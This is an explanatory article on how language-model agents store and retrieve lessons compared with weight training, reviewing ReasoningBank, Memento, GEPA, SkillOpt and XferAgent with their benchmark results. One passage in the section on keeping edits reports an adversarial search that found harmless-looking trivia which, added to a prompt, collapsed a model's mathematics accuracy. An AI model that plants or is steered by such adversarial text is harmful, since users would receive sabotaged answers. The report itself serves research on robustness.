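# Memory and lesson retrieval in language-model agents, and how far they carry reasoning to new tasks

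## Two ways an agent can learn from experience

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. At each step the model reads some text, produces an instruction such as "open this file" or "run the tests", and reads the result before choosing the next step. Companies use such agents to repair software, answer customers and search the web. By default, an agent retains nothing from one task to the next, but its developers can change this in two ways. They can have the agent write lessons to an outside store and read them back later, or they can train the model on what happened so that it acts differently without any notes. Researchers disagree about which method gives an agent lasting skill, and about how much either one improves its work on new tasks.

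### Weights, context and harness

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and stay fixed during ordinary use. Its context is the text it reads before it produces its next output. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. The harness controls what goes into the context, runs the commands the model outputs and ends the run.

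Suppose a coding agent receives a report that a billing program prints the wrong date on some invoices. It first changes the code that displays dates, but the tests still fail. It then writes a short script that runs one bad invoice through the program, notices that only invoices from late in the evening have the wrong date, and traces the fault to a line that reads a UTC timestamp as local time. It corrects the line and the tests pass. The full record of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions during this attempt is called a trajectory. When the run ends, the context disappears and the model's weights are unchanged.

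In *GDPevo*, a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) write an agent's behaviour as P(y | C, θ), the probability of an output y given the context C and the weights θ. Experience can therefore change later behaviour by changing C or θ. Their C includes the prompt, stored memories, instruction files and even the harness code, because a developer can alter all of these without changing θ.

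Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, draw the same distinction by what remains when the stored text is missing. A lesson held in C helps only when the harness supplies it, while a lesson trained into θ is present on every task. They also group adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed, with θ. The distinction does not settle which kind of lesson generalises better because, as Xu and colleagues accept, a model with fixed weights can read an abstract rule in its context and apply it to a case it has never been shown.

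According to the 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, one practical advantage of stored trajectories and strategies, which it calls experiential memory, is that developers avoid the cost of frequent retraining. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, add that people can inspect, correct and delete entries in an outside store, though the store's value depends heavily on how well the system writes and finds those entries. Knowledge in the weights is closer to the model's own computation and harder to inspect or edit.

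### What one episode can leave behind

The date-parsing episode offers several things to keep in external memory, meaning anything an agent holds outside its weights between tasks and reads back through its context:

- the full trajectory, including the failed first edit;
- the script that runs one invoice through the program;
- the note "this repository stores dates in UTC";
- the advice "reproduce the bug before editing".

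A lesson is a short piece of general advice drawn from one or more trajectories. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how debugging experience that yields a lesson can also be used to change the harness. A developer might, for example, change the control loop so that it rejects any edit until the agent has produced a failing test.

To train on the episode, developers would turn the trajectory into training data, and an optimisation procedure would slightly adjust many of the model's weights to make actions like the successful ones more probable. This would leave no sentence about UTC to read or delete. The model might just be more inclined to run the faulty program before editing it when it receives a bug report. It might also have become too ready to suspect time zones, and nobody could discover this by reading a file. One episode would seldom be enough,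 since developers commonly pool many trajectories before they train.

These leftovers differ in how widely they apply. The UTC note is a remembered fact, true of one repository. The script is a task-specific procedure that works as long as invoices keep their format. Reproducing a fault before editing is a reasoning behaviour, a habit of work that could apply to almost any repair. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses a related scheme from psychology: episodic memory for what happened, semantic memory for what is known and procedural memory for how to act. In that scheme the script and the habit both count as procedural, although the script is useless outside the billing program. An agent that scores better after gaining experience may have picked up facts, procedures or habits, and the score alone does not show which. GDPevo's tasks, for example, depend on company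 rules that its makers chose because they are absent from general knowledge, such as one firm's expiry date for invoices. A gain there is good evidence that an agent learned and combined local rules, but much weaker evidence that it reasons better.

The word "skill" is especially ambiguous here. In much of the literature on agents, a skill is a file of written instructions or a script, kept in external memory for a certain kind of task. Zhou and colleagues, in their survey of coding agents, define it as a procedure together with the conditions for using it and the tools it requires. Elsewhere, a skill is an ability that training has put into the weights. A paper can therefore report that an agent "acquired skills" even though its model's weights have not changed. "Skill file" is a less ambiguous name for the stored kind.

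### The memory loop

Most systems with an outside store run the same loop. The agent attempts a task, and a judge, which may be a set of tests or another call to a language model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. A model then writes one or more entries based on the trajectory, and the harness indexes them. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves the entries that look most relevant and inserts them into the context before the agent attempts the task.

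Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. The trajectory on task t depends on the task, the weights θ and the store S as the previous task left it. An updating procedure then turns the old store into a new one. Only S has a time index, because θ stays fixed.

In the invented case the tests pass, so the judge records a success, and the writing step produces the UTC note and the advice about reproducing bugs. Mistakes can enter here. If the tests had covered only invoices from the afternoon, a wrong repair would have passed, and the store would hold a wrong lesson labeled a success. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this memory pollution, meaning that an error made when an entry is written does more damage each time the agent reads it.

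Retrieval usually works by similarity of meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness computes a vector for each entry in advance and one for the new task when it arrives. It then compares them by cosine similarity, which for a task vector q and an entry vector m is

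cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For ordinary text, the value is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. With vectors of only two numbers, a new task at (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to an entry at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.22 to an entry at (0.1, 0.9). Real vectors often have a thousand numbers or more. The harness ranks the entries by similarity and takes the top k, a small number that the developer picks.

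Retrieving more experiences does not always improve an agent's performance. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that an agent succeeded on 39.0% of shopping-site tasks with no memory, 49.7% with one retrieved experience and 44.4% with four.

Similarity is also a rough guide to usefulness. Many systems compare the new task with the description of the old one, and two tasks can be described in the same words but need different solutions. A report that "exported files show the wrong month" will probably retrieve the date-parsing episode, while a report that "the login page loads twice" probably will not, although the advice to reproduce the bug first would suit it just as well. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes a stricter rule, in which the harness first discards entries whose conditions do not hold, such as those about another repository or an older version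 of a library, and then ranks the rest.

An entry that reaches the context may still have no effect. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists four gates that an experience must pass: the store must preserve it, retrieval must find it, the agent must use it, and its use must improve the outcome. A larger store can make preservation more reliable but retrieval less reliable, because more entries compete for the same few places in the context.

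This cycle separates memory from two related techniques. Basic retrieval-augmented generation fetches passages from a library of documents, and a long context window lets a model read more text at once. Han and colleagues point out that neither involves deciding what to write down, when to revise it and when to throw it away.

### Four degrees of reuse

Claims that an agent "learns from experience" cover very different distances between the old task and the new one.

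| Degree of reuse | In the date-parsing case | What could be enough for a gain |
|---|---|---|
| The identical task | The same bug report on the same version of the code | A copy of the old repair |
| A fresh instance of the same task | The same UTC mistake in another file of the billing program | The UTC note, or the script with a new file name |
| A new task of the same family | A rounding error in an unrelated program | The habit of reproducing a bug first |
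| A task in another domain | A customer whose phone has no signal | The same habit, in a form that looks quite different |

A gain at one distance is weak evidence of a gain at the next, because each step down the table removes a shortcut. An agent that has stored its old repair can score perfectly on the identical task and get no help from that repair on the rounding error. Experience from one task can also make the agent worse at another, which is called negative transfer. For example, in a repository that stores dates in local time, the UTC note would lead the agent to break working code.

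Zhao and colleagues built this separation into their experiments. After an update to the store, they let the agent retry the task it had just failed. They separately tested it on a fixed set of held-out tasks, which it had not seen while gathering experience. Success on the retries often did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

Test tasks can also be too different from the practice tasks. Zhou and colleagues, who designed GDPevo, observe that if the two are unrelated, the practice may contain nothing useful for the test, so a lack of improvement does not show that the agent cannot learn. A fair test needs different tasks that share something a person can name, such as a rule, a workflow or a cause. Papers also disagree on how far apart two domains are. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives reusing Python debugging advice in Java as an example of transfer across domains. In the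 table above, this would be a new task of the same family, a much smaller step than from software to telephones. The survey leaves open how to tell which memories will generalise.

### The no-memory baseline

Suppose an agent solves 40% of its first fifty tasks and 55% of the next fifty. It may have learned something, or the later tasks may have been easier. The way to find out is to run the same agent on the same tasks with its external memory empty, which is the no-memory baseline. If the agent without memory also solves 54% of the later tasks, memory contributed one percentage point and not fifteen. In the notation of *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* the quantity of interest is

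ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t),

the performance at time t with the accumulated store minus the performance after a reset. For weight-based learning, meaning any method that trains the model or an adapter on experience, there is no store to empty, and the natural comparison is the model as it was before training.

The two runs have to match in everything except memory. An agent that retries a failed task gets a second attempt as well as a memory, and a second attempt helps even without the memory. Other checks give the comparison agent the same amount of computation, or the raw history instead of the selected entries. An average can hide losses. For example, if an agent solves eight tasks out of a hundred that it used to fail, but fails six that it used to solve, the average shows only the net gain of two.

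Even a clean no-memory baseline does not show that the content of the memory caused the gain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a study of research agents, compared agents given memory cards matched to their task with agents given shuffled cards, which were for the wrong task. With Anthropic's Sonnet model, the matched cards raised the score by 14.7 points over no memory, and the shuffled cards raised it by 14.9. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The comparison covers only four tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, with only the no-memory baseline, readers would have attributed the gain to the lessons on the matched cards, although the shuffled cards produced about the same gain.

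Three test environments recur in this research. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, in which the agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. In Tau-squared-Bench, the agent plays a customer-service worker who talks with a simulated customer and uses tools over many turns. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants, with short answers that are easy to check. Many of the questions require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Results from one kind of environment do not necessarily hold in another. In *EvoMemBench* (2026), experience carried between environments helped fairly steadily in tool-use tasks, but in ALFWorld it was more likely to make no difference or do harm.

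## The view that stored lessons can stand in for training

Some researchers hold that a capable model with fixed weights can learn most of what a job requires from text. On this view, an agent that fails at a company's refund procedure probably hasn't been told the relevant rule, and a page of good instructions will fix that sooner than a training run. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) rest their argument on how much information each method uses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely, usually reduces an attempt to a single score. The record of the same attempt also contains the model's reasoning, its tools' output and often an error message. A language model can read all of this, so it may learn from a handful of attempts what would take thousands to learn through training.

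Other arguments for this view are practical. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, point out that outsiders often cannot train the strongest commercial models but can give them a file to read. A developer can optimise such a file once, audit it as plain text and reuse it with other models. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that changing the weights requires training infrastructure and a new round of safety checks, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages old abilities. Deleting a bad note is much easier. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system built around this advantage. With each approved skill file, the system keeps a record of where the file applies, what effect its author expected, how it performed in testing and possible reasons to withdraw it.

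Supporters also have reason to expect text to become more effective as models improve. Earlier work on prompts found that worked examples often helped more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues found the reverse, and they credit the change mainly to newer models' ability to follow instructions and reflect on their own output.

### What earlier systems stored

Reflexion (2023) had an agent write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task. Voyager (2023), an agent that played Minecraft, saved working programs in a library and reused them. ExpeL (2024) added a practice phase, in which the agent gathered trajectories and a model turned them into general rules in ordinary language. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) stored sequences of steps that recurred in successful trajectories. In Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025), the model kept a running sheet of useful strategies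 while it answered the test questions, so it needed no practice phase.

None of these systems changed a model's weights, but they differed in which tasks their memories were meant to help with. A Reflexion note helped the agent retry the same task, while an ExpeL rule was supposed to help with tasks the agent had not yet seen.

### Learning without an answer key

A deployed agent often has nobody to tell it whether it succeeded. ReasoningBank, the memory system by Ouyang and colleagues, therefore uses the agent's own model as the judge. After each task, the model reads the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and outputs "success" or "failure". On shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, these verdicts were correct 72.7% of the time. To test how much the errors mattered, the researchers flipped a chosen share of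 the true outcomes. The agent did about equally well with verdicts that were 70% to 90% accurate, and best with perfect ones.

The model then writes up to three lessons. After a success it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure it looks for the cause and writes advice to prevent a repeat. The researchers instruct it to write lessons that apply beyond the particular website or request. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short body of advice. In one example, a user asks for the date of their first purchase. The agent without memory looks only at the "Recent Orders" table and gives the wrong date. The agent with a stored hint to look further opens the full order history and finds the right one.

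For a new request, the harness retrieves only the lessons from the single most similar past request. At each step, the agent must state whether it will use each lesson. New lessons are added to the store, and old ones are never merged or deleted. Ouyang and colleagues kept these parts simple so that any gain would come from the lessons' content.

On 684 WebArena tasks that arrived one at a time, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agent Workflow Memory and Synapse, which stores whole trajectories, did worse than ReasoningBank with all three models. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, ReasoningBank raised the share repaired from 34.2% to 38.8% with Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro. The agent also needed fewer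 steps, so judging and writing lessons increased the total text the models processed by only about 4%.

The evidence that these lessons transfer across websites is much weaker. WebArena has only 29 tasks that span several sites, and the reported gains on them are from three solved tasks to four with Flash, from two to four with Pro, and from none to one with Claude. On websites from unfamiliar domains in the Mind2Web benchmark, memory with Flash raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6% and the share of tasks with every step correct from 1.0% to 1.6%.

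Adding lessons from failures to lessons from successes raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. But adding failed trajectories to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a workflow copied from a failure repeats the failure. The researchers did not test lessons from failures alone in this comparison.

Ouyang and colleagues also combined memory with several parallel attempts at each task. The agent tries the same task five times with the same retrieved lessons. The model then compares the attempts, looks for what separates the good ones from the bad, and writes at most five lessons from the whole set. It also picks the attempt that it considers best. The success rates on the shopping tasks with Flash were:

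| | One attempt | Best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.0% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 49.7% | 55.1% |

Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a synergy, in which better memory makes extra attempts more productive and extra attempts produce better memory. If the two effects were additive, the last figure would be 52.9%. The synergy therefore adds about two percentage points, or four of the 187 shopping tasks. The gain from memory alone is much larger and better supported.

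### Learning which case to reuse

Since a similar case is not always a useful one, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, tried to learn from experience which cases help. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made in sequence. In a state s, an agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. To this they add a memory M, a bank of past cases that each record a state, an action and a reward. The probability that the agent takes action a is then

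π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over all the cases c in the bank. The factor μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p_LLM is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading it. The language model stays fixed, so the agent can improve only through additions to M and changes to μ.

To improve μ, the researchers estimate a value Q(s, c), which is the reward to expect from using case c in state s. They want to favour valuable cases without always picking the same one, and they derive the best rule for doing so:

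μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ_c′ exp(Q(s, c′)/α).

The number α controls how widely the choices spread. If a bank holds two cases with values of 0.8 and 0.5, the rule picks the better case 95% of the time with α = 0.1, but only 57% of the time with α = 1.

The working system is simpler. A planner, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the retrieved cases and divides a research question into subtasks, which a second model carries out with web search and other tools. Zhou and colleagues treat each question as a single decision, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Q then becomes the estimated probability that a case is a good reference for the question. A small neural network computes Q, and the harness retrieves the few cases with the highest values.

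That network learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its weights to reduce prediction errors. The phrase "without fine-tuning LLMs" in the paper's subtitle is accurate about the language model, but other weights in the agent do change with experience. The full version of Memento stores its lessons as text and uses trained weights to choose which ones to read. A second version picks cases by cosine similarity and trains nothing.

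In practice the trained selector added little. Over five rounds on a collection of question-answering datasets, it beat the untrained version by 0.6 to 1.0 points. After the fifth round, accuracy was 85.4% with the trained selector, 84.9% with cosine similarity and 84.5% with no cases at all. The agent without cases also improved by almost six points over the five rounds, so stored cases explain very little of the overall improvement.

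Zhou and colleagues got larger gains in a test of transfer. They filled the bank with cases from four question-answering datasets and tested the agent on three others, giving it the four most relevant cases for each question. The gains ranged from 4.7 points on MuSiQue, measured by word overlap with the right answer, to 9.6 points on Bamboogle, where another model graded the answers. The researchers call the three test datasets out-of-distribution because their questions differ in style and subject, but all seven datasets consist of factual questions that the agent answers by searching the web. MuSiQue's questions also combine several facts in much the same way as those of HotpotQA, one of the four source datasets. The result is good evidence for transfer to new tasks of the same family, but the experiment did not test transfer to other kinds of work.

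Memento also outscored agents that other groups had trained for web research, averaging 66.6 against 51.8 for the best of them. Those agents ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, while Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Without stored cases, Memento still scored 59.9, so more than half of its lead came from better models and the planning setup.

### Rewriting prompts instead of training

Agrawal and colleagues made a fairer comparison between text and training by using the same model for both. It remains the strongest single piece of evidence for this view. To improve a prompt, their method, GEPA, first runs it on three practice tasks. A language model then reads the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

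A search that always rewrites the best prompt so far tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA therefore keeps every prompt that achieves the top score on at least one validation task, then drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It randomly picks the next prompt to rewrite, favoring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a version that always rewrote the best prompt.

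One of the prompts shows what GEPA learns. It is used to write the second search query in a system that answers questions from several documents. The original prompt was a single line, while GEPA's version runs to several paragraphs and tells the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region. The instructions combine a general strategy with knowledge of this particular system. Agrawal and colleagues encourage this mixture by asking the rewriting model to include "niche and domain specific factual information" as well as strategies.

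The training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It makes a group of attempts at the same question, here twelve, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Untouched model | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
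| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact instructions about output) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
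| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and by six points on average. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over whole runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO, and most of GEPA's attempts were used for validation.

The training side of the comparison is weak. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, so on those benchmarks GEPA beat a training run that had barely worked. Agrawal and colleagues mostly trained an adapter, although they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer. They also note that recent projects give GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. Their results show that, with a few thousand attempts on a small model, revising text brings faster gains than training.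 A longer or better-tuned training run might still do better.

The two largest gains came on benchmarks where the model works inside a fixed search system, and a prompt can tell it what the other parts of that system need. Competition mathematics has few such local rules, and training beat GEPA there by six points. That test was small, with 30 questions and five attempts at each, so the difference was nine answers out of 150. The two methods scored almost the same on the other mathematics benchmark. These results fit the idea that text is best at supplying missing information, but two benchmarks are too few to establish it.

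### Keeping an edit only if it helps

Text can also make a model worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for prompt additions that would make a model fail. Adding irrelevant trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to the instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of its replies ended with the answer placeholder instead of an answer. A person checking the prompt would have taken the trivia for harmless clutter.

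Ordinary advice can also make an agent perform worse. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a skill file that a language model wrote in one go lowered GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about office documents, from 50.0% to 20.4%. A human-written skill file lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate in ALFWorld from 73.1% to 56.7%.

SkillOpt, the system that Yang and colleagues built, deals with this by testing every edit. An optimiser model reads batches of successful and failed trajectories and proposes additions, deletions and replacements to a single skill file. A limit on the number of edits per step stops it from rewriting everything at once. The harness then runs the agent with the old file s and the edited file s′ on a separate set of validation tasks, D, and accepts the edit only if

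(1/|D|) Σ_x r_x(s′) > (1/|D|) Σ_x r_x(s),

where r_x is the score on task x, between 0 and 1. In words, the average score has to rise, and a tie counts as a rejection. The optimiser also sees which edits failed and how much they lowered the score, so that it can avoid proposing them again. A third set of tasks, which plays no part in these decisions, provides the final result.

SkillOpt's finished files contain between 300 and 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and come from only one to four accepted edits. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they raised the average score across six benchmarks by 23.5 points. SkillOpt matched or beat every rival in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness tested.

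The kind of help the skill files gave seems to vary by benchmark. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% without a skill file, 72.9% with one written by people and 80.7% with SkillOpt's. Anyone who could write down how to do the job could therefore have achieved most of that gain. On LiveMathematicianBench, a mathematics benchmark, the human-written file raised the score only from 37.6% to 38.4%, while SkillOpt's raised it to 66.9%. This large gain supports the view that text is enough, and it is harder to attribute to local conventions. With GPT-5.4, however, SkillOpt improved the score on the same benchmark only from 36.8% to 44.0%.

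Unlike SkillOpt, Trace2Skill has no validation test for edits, according to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026). It saves a revised file if the file has changed and passes structural checks. SkillOpt did better than Trace2Skill on all six benchmarks with GPT-5.5, but the two methods differ in too many ways to credit the validation test alone. *SkillAdam* (2026) argues that existing methods for revising skill files are often unstable because feedback from the latest round can overwrite a correction that was working.

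Testing lessons before storing them requires tasks with reliable scores, as reinforcement learning does, and many settings where agents work have no such tasks. ReasoningBank does not need scored tasks, but it cannot catch a harmful lesson before storing it. None of these systems therefore both learns from unlabelled experience and provides well-tested lessons.

### Moving memories between models and agents

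A trained adapter fits only the model it was trained with. If written lessons work for any model, an organisation can replace its model and keep what the old one learned. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts that GEPA had written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Yang and colleagues report that a spreadsheet skill file developed with GPT-5.4 helped every smaller GPT model they tried. Another spreadsheet skill file, developed in OpenAI's Codex harness, raised the score in Anthropic's Claude Code by 59.7 points. The agent must have been failing at least about 60% of the tasks without the file, so the file may have supplied basic instructions, such as how to deliver a finished spreadsheet.

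Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes the memory system they studied, ran a more direct test. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of Tau-Bench, the benchmark family that includes Tau-squared-Bench. The agent has to find the bank's rules among some 700 policy documents, and it succeeds only if the bank's database ends in exactly the right state. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each tried every task four times. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

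Over the four rounds, this raised Mistral's average success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% and Claude's from 24.8% to 39.7%. When Mistral was told only whether it had passed or failed, it reached 10.3%. The researchers then froze each model's store of notes and gave it to the other model. Mistral scored 28.9% with Claude's notes, and Claude scored 31.4% with Mistral's. Claude gained even from a much weaker model's notes, though the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 11.9 points. Mistral did better with Claude's notes than with its own, partly because Claude's store was full from the start, while Mistral had begun its own run with an empty one.

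The swap used the same 97 tasks from which the agents had built the stores, and some of the rules came from the correct solutions to those tasks. Tablan and colleagues reply that the stores do not simply contain answers, since the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent must recognise when a rule applies. That is reasonable, but the test is still close to repeating the same tasks. It shows that one model can use another's notes on a problem. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure transfer to unseen types of task.

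Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, another 2026 study, which found that a model using another model's memory could also do worse than it did with no memory. The stored text had preserved the original model's stylistic shortcuts along with knowledge about the task. For instance, a strong model's note might leave out a step that a weaker model needs.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, studied sharing between agents that run on the same model but have different histories and sometimes different harnesses. Each agent keeps its own store and contributes to a common one, after removing the original task and the answer. For a new task, the system looks for relevant entries in both stores and favours those that other agents used successfully. On 301 GAIA test questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the results were:

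| Memory system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| XferAgent | 52.2% |
| No memory | 48.2% |
| ExpGraph | 47.5% |
| AgentKB | 46.5% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.2% |
| Mem0 | 44.9% |
| LightMem | 41.9% |

All five rival systems did worse than the agent without memory, including ReasoningBank, which had improved results with every model tested in its original paper. Li and colleagues adapted the rivals to their own setup, and another team might have got better results from them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a memory system that helps in one setting will help in the next. When Li and colleagues limited XferAgent to each agent's own experience, it scored 46.8%, also below the agent without memory. With only the shared experience, it scored 50.8%.

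XferAgent's four-point lead may be due to chance. In a separate check on 45 questions, Li and colleagues varied two settings that turned out to have no effect on which experiences the agent received. Accuracy still moved by as much as 11 points, which can only be chance. Chance matters less with 301 questions, but it could easily produce a lead of twelve correct answers. Li and colleagues also let agents on two different harnesses share experience, and accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 40.4% with two agents to 55.0% with eight. The eight agents had also gathered four times as much experience, so the gain may have come from the larger store rather than the variety of agents.

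### Where the memories and the test tasks come from

Most of these studies take their memories and their test tasks from the same benchmark. ReasoningBank learns from WebArena tasks while working through WebArena. SkillOpt's main results come from learning on one part of a dataset and testing on another, and XferAgent carries experience from GAIA's validation questions to its test questions. Splitting a benchmark this way prevents an agent from reusing a stored answer, but the two parts still share websites, file formats and marking rules. A skill file that explains what output SpreadsheetBench requires will raise scores on new SpreadsheetBench tasks, but it may not help an accountant with a different kind of spreadsheet.

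Gains are often smaller or less reliable when the practice and test tasks differ more. IFBench uses test instructions chosen to be unlike those available for practice, and GEPA improved Qwen3 8B's score there by only 1.7 points, its smallest gain for that model on any of the benchmarks tested. On IFBench, a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts scored 8.7 points below the untouched model with Qwen3 8B, but gained 8.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini. Yang and colleagues found some improvement when they moved a skill file from one mathematics benchmark, OlympiadBench, to another, Omni-MATH, but both consist of competition problems.

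The banking experiment contains a more direct test. The agents went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so by the later tasks of the first round the store already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. If those lessons had carried over to new tasks, the agents with memory should have done clearly better in that round. Mistral with corrections solved nine of the 97, against five or six in the other two conditions, and Claude solved 26 with memory and 22 without. Tablan and colleagues regard both results as level with the baseline. They suspect this is because of the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule, so lessons from one task are of little use in another.

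## The view that lasting skill requires changing the weights

By the end of the banking experiment, each agent had a long list of rules but the same weights as at the start. Xu and colleagues base their argument on this kind of fact, which they write as θ_t = θ_0, where θ_t is the weights after t sessions and θ_0 is the original weights. The store of notes can grow without limit, and the agent may do much better work with it. But if the harness withholds the notes, the agent is no more capable than it was before its first session.

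Xu and colleagues compare the store to a diary, which helps its owner only when open at the right page, so they call it a memo. They reserve the term "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the model or another trained part of the agent.

### The frozen novice

Xu and colleagues call an agent that only takes notes a frozen novice. The comparison comes from a 1981 study in which the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found that novices sorted physics problems by surface features, such as whether they involved an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principle, such as conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the experts had reorganised what they knew, rather than only storing more problems. In people this requires physical changes in the brain, and here Xu and colleagues cite complementary learning systems, a theory of how the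 brain turns single episodes into general knowledge.

Adding notes to an agent's memory doesn't change the model that reads them. Retrieval by similarity can also repeat the novice's error of matching problems by their surface features, since a new problem about an inclined plane will tend to bring back old problems about inclined planes.

A modern language model has already learned about conservation of energy from its training text, so the analogy with a physics novice is limited. The model is a novice in subjects that its training did not cover, such as one company's legal conventions or a clinical protocol published last month. Xu and colleagues say their argument applies to the same kinds of domain.

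Part of the argument is also true by definition, since a frozen model's weights do not change however well the agent performs with its notes. Whether this makes the agent worse at new tasks is a separate question, which Xu and colleagues address with a theorem.

### A theorem about unseen combinations

Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and some rule gives the right answer for each pair of them. For example, the concepts might be drugs, and the answer might be whether two of them are safe to combine. There are N = k(k−1)/2 pairs. The agent has seen the answers for n of them, and the test is equally likely to draw any of the N pairs.

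An agent with an outside store can look up the n pairs it has seen, and the theorem assumes that it always gets these right. For any other pair, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. The theorem assumes that it succeeds at most a share ā of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · ā.

If the target accuracy is 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate that the user will tolerate, rearranging gives the smallest number of pairs the store must hold:

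n ≥ N · (1 − δ − ā) / (1 − ā).

For a target of 90%, the formula gives these minimums:

| Accuracy on unseen pairs (ā) | 20 concepts, 190 pairs | 40 concepts, 780 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 152 | 624 |
| 0.85 | 64 | 260 |
| 0.9 | no minimum | no minimum |

Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of pairs to store, because the number of pairs grows with the square of k.

The calculation is different for a learner that changes its weights. By a standard result in statistical learning theory, a suitable learner needs a number of examples on the order of

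(d · log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ,

where d measures the complexity of the set of rules the learner considers, and β is the chance of failure that the user accepts. The number of concepts matters only if adding concepts makes the rule more complex. With a simple rule, a learner may need no more examples for forty concepts than for twenty.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. The concepts are numbers, and the answer for a and b is the remainder after dividing ab + c by a prime number p, where c is an unknown constant. With p = 101 and c = 17, the answer for 7 and 9 is 80. A learner that knows the form of the rule can subtract 7 × 9 = 63 from 80 to find that c is 17, and then answer every other pair.

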